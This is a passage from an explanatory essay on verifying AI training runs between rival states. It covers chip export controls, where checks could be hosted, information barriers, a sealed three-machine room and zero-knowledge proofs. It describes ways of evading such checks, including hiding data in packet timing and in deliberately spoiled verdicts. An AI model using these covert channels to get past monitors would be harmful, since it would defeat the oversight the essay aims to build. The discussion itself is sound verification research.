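Anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a Chinese company needs a US licence, even if the chips are for the company's data centre in another country. The requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The controls depend on a chip's performance rather than its maker, so they cover AMD's accelerators as well as NVIDIA's. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reports that Beijing criticised US guidance on overseas subsidiaries, although lawyers considered the guidance a clarification of existing rules.

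The United States approves some sales to China of the H200, an NVIDIA chip from the generation before Blackwell. The commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that very few had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Kessler has also pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

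China also restricts chip imports, and by August 2026 it was admitting H200s under licences it granted case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The US reportedly licenses each buyer for up to 100,000 chips, but most of them have to stay outside the mainland. A Chinese lab that wants to run a check at home on NVIDIA chips therefore needs permission from both governments.

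The check would need few chips. Replaying the 3,000 steps in the earlier example would occupy 150 B300s for the length of the run. In theory, 375 H200s could do the same. If both governments wanted the check, the number of chips required would hardly be an obstacle.

### Rented chips and model weights

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency in charge of export controls, had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export. The law firm Wiley traces this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

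The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide Chinese companies with a significant amount of computing power. A data centre that later starts serving such customers also needs a licence. The bureau decides applications case by case.

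Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800 and the limit is about 760 H200s. The 375 chips in the example would be under the limit. But networked data centres that share their work count as one, and a host's other Chinese customers may count towards the same total.

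Staying below the limit may not remove the need for a licence. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes a US policy from May 2025 under which chips for a cloud provider may need a licence if the provider trains models for Chinese parties. Americans who help to train such models may sometimes also need one, and a lawyer would have to say whether replaying somebody else's training steps counts as help.

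If American and Chinese partners trained a model together on 50,000 B300s outside the United States, they would exceed the limit by a factor of about 165. They would need a licence for the training run anyway, and could use the same application to ask for permission to cross-check it.

US export rules are now looser for models than for chips. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* placed the weights of certain advanced closed models under export control. The bureau never enforced that rule, and in November 2026 it removed the category for model weights, leaving no US export control written specifically for them. Other export rules, such as those on military uses, may still apply to a particular model.

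### Huawei chips outside China

The main US obstacle to using Huawei's accelerators is General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to deal in goods they know are connected to a violation of US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) says that Huawei probably developed or produced its Ascend chips in violation of those rules, and that anyone using them risks enforcement action.

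The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples, but it covers any Chinese chip above the same performance threshold. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* explains that the guidance applies to people inside and outside the United States who use, sell, export or finance the chips. The guidance evidently hasn't stopped Chinese companies from training on Ascends at home, but an American lab or a host country that depends on trade with the United States has more reason to comply.

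The law firm Freshfields describes the risk as dealing in these chips without the bureau's authorisation, which implies that the bureau could authorise a check. The bureau also said it did not intend to pursue anyone who obtains such a chip solely to analyse its technical capabilities. That would presumably cover the experiments needed to build an emulator of Huawei's Cube unit, but not regular use of Ascends to check training.

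If checks became routine, the bureau could write a standing exception instead of judging each application. It already has one for equipment that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors use. It has no exception for AI inspectors because no AI treaty exists yet.

### Where a check could take place

The partners could put both makers' chips in one building, check at home on their own chips, use a neutral host, or avoid the controlled chips altogether. Each choice requires something different to cross a border:

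| Arrangement | What has to move | Main permission needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both makers' chips in the trainer's building in China | American chips | A US export licence and a Chinese import licence |
| Both makers' chips in the trainer's building in the United States | Huawei chips | US authorisation to use them |
| Each state checks at home | Weights, data and code | No chip licence |
| A neutral country hosts the check | Both makers' chips, plus weights, data and code | US authorisation for the Huawei chips, and often a licence for the American ones |
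| Older chips, or an emulator on ordinary processors | Few or no controlled chips | Probably none for the chips |

If both makers' chips are in the trainer's building, the model never has to leave it. The check can then be as strong as the chips allow, provided the checker can guard its own machine. That is difficult because the trainer controls the building's doors, power and cooling, and has a strong motive to tamper with a machine that might reveal any cheating.

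When each state runs its checks at home, the other cannot tamper with the checking machine. This makes the check very independent, but even one shared checkpoint reveals the model. That exposure harms partners who have agreed to share the finished weights much less than rivals training separate models, so checking at home is probably the best choice for a joint project. One partner could still leave halfway through with the latest checkpoint and finish the training alone.

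A neutral host would need the most permissions. Singapore, an obvious candidate, is one of five countries (with Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil) that the November rule singles out because of the risk that chips will be diverted. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced American chips there, unless they file reports and the recipient belongs to a company headquartered in the United States. The rule also covers American chips inside foreign products, so building the chips into a locally made machine wouldn't avoid the licence requirement.

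The host might not escape the limit on computing power by operating the machine itself, since Morrison Foerster describes the rule as covering power supplied "to or for" Chinese companies. Using the Huawei chips would risk enforcement action. The US Commerce Department has also said it will consider import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion, so a host would want Washington's written approval.

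If a third country hosted the chips, neither rival would control the building, and the host could supply a third machine to help settle disagreements. But the model would have to leave its owner's territory, and the host's intelligence service might copy it.

Older chips face fewer export restrictions, but they are much slower. NVIDIA's V100, from 2017, probably falls below the main performance thresholds, and about 500 of them have enough memory for the training state of a trillion-weight model. However, the V100's matrix units support neither bfloat16 nor 8-bit floating-point numbers, so the checker would have to run much of a modern training step on ordinary cores at about an eighth of the speed. One advantage of the V100's age is that its designers could not easily have aimed a trojan at the training methods of 2026, although a later driver update could still contain one.

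Export controls on accelerators barely affect an emulator that runs on ordinary processors. But such an emulator is too slow to run many whole training steps, and an American checker would still lack an emulator for Huawei's chips.

Sending single operations abroad for checking reveals the model slowly. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices involves at most about 17 million weights, so 300 such checks would reveal at most about half a per cent of a trillion-weight model. After 900,000 checks, which six desktop computers could manage in the earlier example, the checker would probably have seen every part of the model at some point in training.

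### Why a replay can leak the model

A replay needs the weights, the optimizer state, the batch and the training code, which is almost everything a rival would need to copy the model and continue training it. Withholding the trainer's result from the second machine prevents it from simply copying that result, but doesn't keep the model secret, because the result is only one update away from the starting state.

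Somebody also has to control the machine that does the replay. If the checker controls it, the machine could send the model to the checker's government, but if the trainer does, the checker has no reason to believe the result.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. To confirm that an object is a warhead, they can measure the radiation it gives off, but a detailed measurement also reveals how the warhead is built. One solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the measurement and displays only a yes or a no. The owner of the warhead has to trust the device to reveal nothing else, and the inspector has to trust it not to accept a fake.

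Cankaya cites two American examples. CIVET analyses radiation detector readings with jointly developed software, on simple hardware that both sides can inspect completely. TRIS uses hardware built only to analyse a compressed version of the radiation spectrum. Both show that a device can process secret measurements and release only a short answer, but no arms treaty has yet relied on such a device to authenticate warheads.

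The Princeton researchers Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser tried to make such a device easier to trust by using old electronics. In 2019 they published a prototype built around the 6502, a 1970s processor also used in the Apple II home computer. The processor's designers did not know it would be used to inspect warheads, so they had no reason to hide a backdoor for that purpose. It also has only about 3,500 transistors, few enough for an inspector to examine under a microscope.

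This approach doesn't extend to training, because a processor simple enough to inspect this way couldn't recompute a training step in any useful time. One of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips has 208 billion transistors, about 60 million times as many as the 6502. According to Cankaya, nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

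### A sealed room with three machines

Cankaya's answer is the system of at least three separately sourced machines mentioned earlier, in which the trainer, the checker and a third party each trust a different one. The working paper puts them in a sealed room inside the trainer's data centre, with no network connection except a few closely watched links. Applied to a training step, a check would go like this:

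1. The checker sends in the number of the step it has chosen, over a one-way link.
2. The trainer supplies the starting state, the batch, the code and the claimed result. Optical splitters send identical copies to all three machines, which compare them with the hashes that the trainer committed to earlier.
3. Each machine replays the step and decides whether the claimed result is correct.
4. The machines compare their verdicts. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.
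5. If they agree, a short message goes to both sides. When the result is correct, it might contain only the hashes that the checker asked about.

The two sides have to trust only the parts that direct the light. A common type of optical splitter is two glass fibers fused together, with no transistors or software, so both sides can inspect it under a microscope. The one-way link can use an optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction. The sending end also has no light detector, and the receiving end has no laser. The trainer also watches the link for signals going the wrong way.

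A message can carry secrets in its timing as well as its contents. *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, an earlier post by Cankaya, cites a study which found that the gaps between packets on a busy one-gigabit link could carry up to about 82,000 bits a second. Over 100 days, that comes to 88 gigabytes, which is only about 4 per cent of a model with a trillion 16-bit weights but far more than the training code takes up.

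To prevent this, the trainer's own equipment reads every outgoing message, converts it from light to an electrical signal and back, and sends it on at a random time. A splitter returns a copy of the new message to the checker's machine, which wrote the original. If the trainer has changed a "fail" into a "pass", that machine can detect the change.

Inside each machine, a simple controller checks the results of a fast accelerator, so nobody has to trust the accelerator. TrustGuard, a design from Princeton, offers some evidence that a small device can do this. A separate "sentry" repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic and holds back the processor's output until the results match. The sentry's logic takes only 3,543 lines of hardware description code. Its designers tested it in simulation and built a prototype.

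Checking a chip vendor requires accelerators from different makers, though Cankaya would also allow the trainer's own type of chip. If a Chinese checker installed Ascend chips in an American data centre, the partners would again need US authorisation, so the sealed room solves the secrecy problem only where export rules allow the chips in.

### What could still go wrong in the room

The checker's machine could leak information by deliberately giving a wrong verdict. The machines would then disagree and release nothing, but the checker would notice that the usual message was missing. Cankaya counts this as one bit leaked per fault, which is the reason for the proposed limit on unexplained mismatches.

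A spy could get more than one bit out of each fault by choosing which check to spoil. In a series of 3,000 checks, a single fault can come in 3,000 different places, so its position alone conveys between 11 and 12 bits. Ten faults could convey about 94 bits:

log₂(number of ways to choose 10 checks out of 3,000) ≈ 94

A 94-bit leak is too small to contain a model, but it could reveal the answers to 94 yes-or-no questions about the training data, or most of a 128-bit encryption key. According to Cankaya, even a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter. The trainer could reduce the leak by releasing one verdict for a whole batch of checks, so that the checker couldn't tell which had failed. But the checker would then learn about a genuine mismatch later and in less detail.

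Accidental faults make this harder to control. If the machines have to use a tolerance, a result close to the limit may pass on one maker's chips and fail on another's. The room would count this as a disagreement, and a spy could hide deliberate faults among such cases. Bit-exact emulation would help because uncompromised machines would then almost always agree.

Cankaya lists many other open problems. Nobody has settled how to install the machines or supply them with power without creating a way for information to leak. Both sides would also need a reason to trust the device that produces the data entering the splitter. Putting a room in every data centre would create more places to guard, but sharing a few rooms would mean moving secret data between buildings.

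Size is another difficulty. Cankaya imagines a room that might hold as few as three server racks, which would be easier to guard than a data centre. But the training state of a trillion-weight model fills at least 125 Ascend 910C chips, so a room for replaying whole training steps would probably have to be larger.

The trainer's records also have to describe what its chips actually did. To check this, Cankaya proposes taps that hash traffic on the data centre's network. In a cluster that only runs finished models, a tap can watch a group of a few hundred chips. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange gradients, so the taps would have to surround the entire cluster or keep up with its fastest internal links. Cankaya and colleagues have so far tested a version of the tap only in simulation, and the room as a whole exists only as a design.

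### Proving a step without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed room unnecessary. This cryptographic method lets the trainer prove that a computation gives a certain result without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. The trainer would create the proof in its own data centre, and the checker would verify it on its own computer.

Proving that each training step was computed correctly would replace cross-checking, because the checker wouldn't need a rival's accelerator. If a tampered chip computed a step incorrectly, the trainer could not produce a valid proof that the step was correct, whichever chips it used. Neither the chips nor the model's weights would have to cross a border.

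The proofs take far too much computing for this today. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which needed 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-weight Llama model on 2,048 tokens. The same chip can run that forward pass without a proof in less than a second. A training step of DeepSeek's smaller V4 model processes 75.5 million tokens. At zkLLM's speed, one A100 would need about 340 days to prove just the forward pass of that step.

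The backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. If proofs for it took proportionally longer, proving 3,000 steps within 100 days would occupy about 31,000 A100s. Cankaya cites a survey's forecast that specialised hardware will make the proofs 10 to 100 times faster. With a 100-fold speedup, the same work would take about 310 chips, which a large developer could easily afford.

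Rounding is a problem here too, because zero-knowledge proofs work with integers, while accelerators mostly train with floating-point numbers. zkLLM proves an integer version of the model, which behaves almost the same as the original but doesn't give identical results. To prove exactly what an A100 computed, the trainer would have to run an emulator of the A100 inside the proof, which Cankaya considers an open problem. Training in integers would avoid this problem, if developers could do it without making the model worse.

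Most of these systems also reveal the model's architecture, such as the number of layers, because the proof has to follow the structure of the computation. Cankaya cites one method that hides everything except the model's approximate size, but it works only for convolutional networks, which are mostly used for images.
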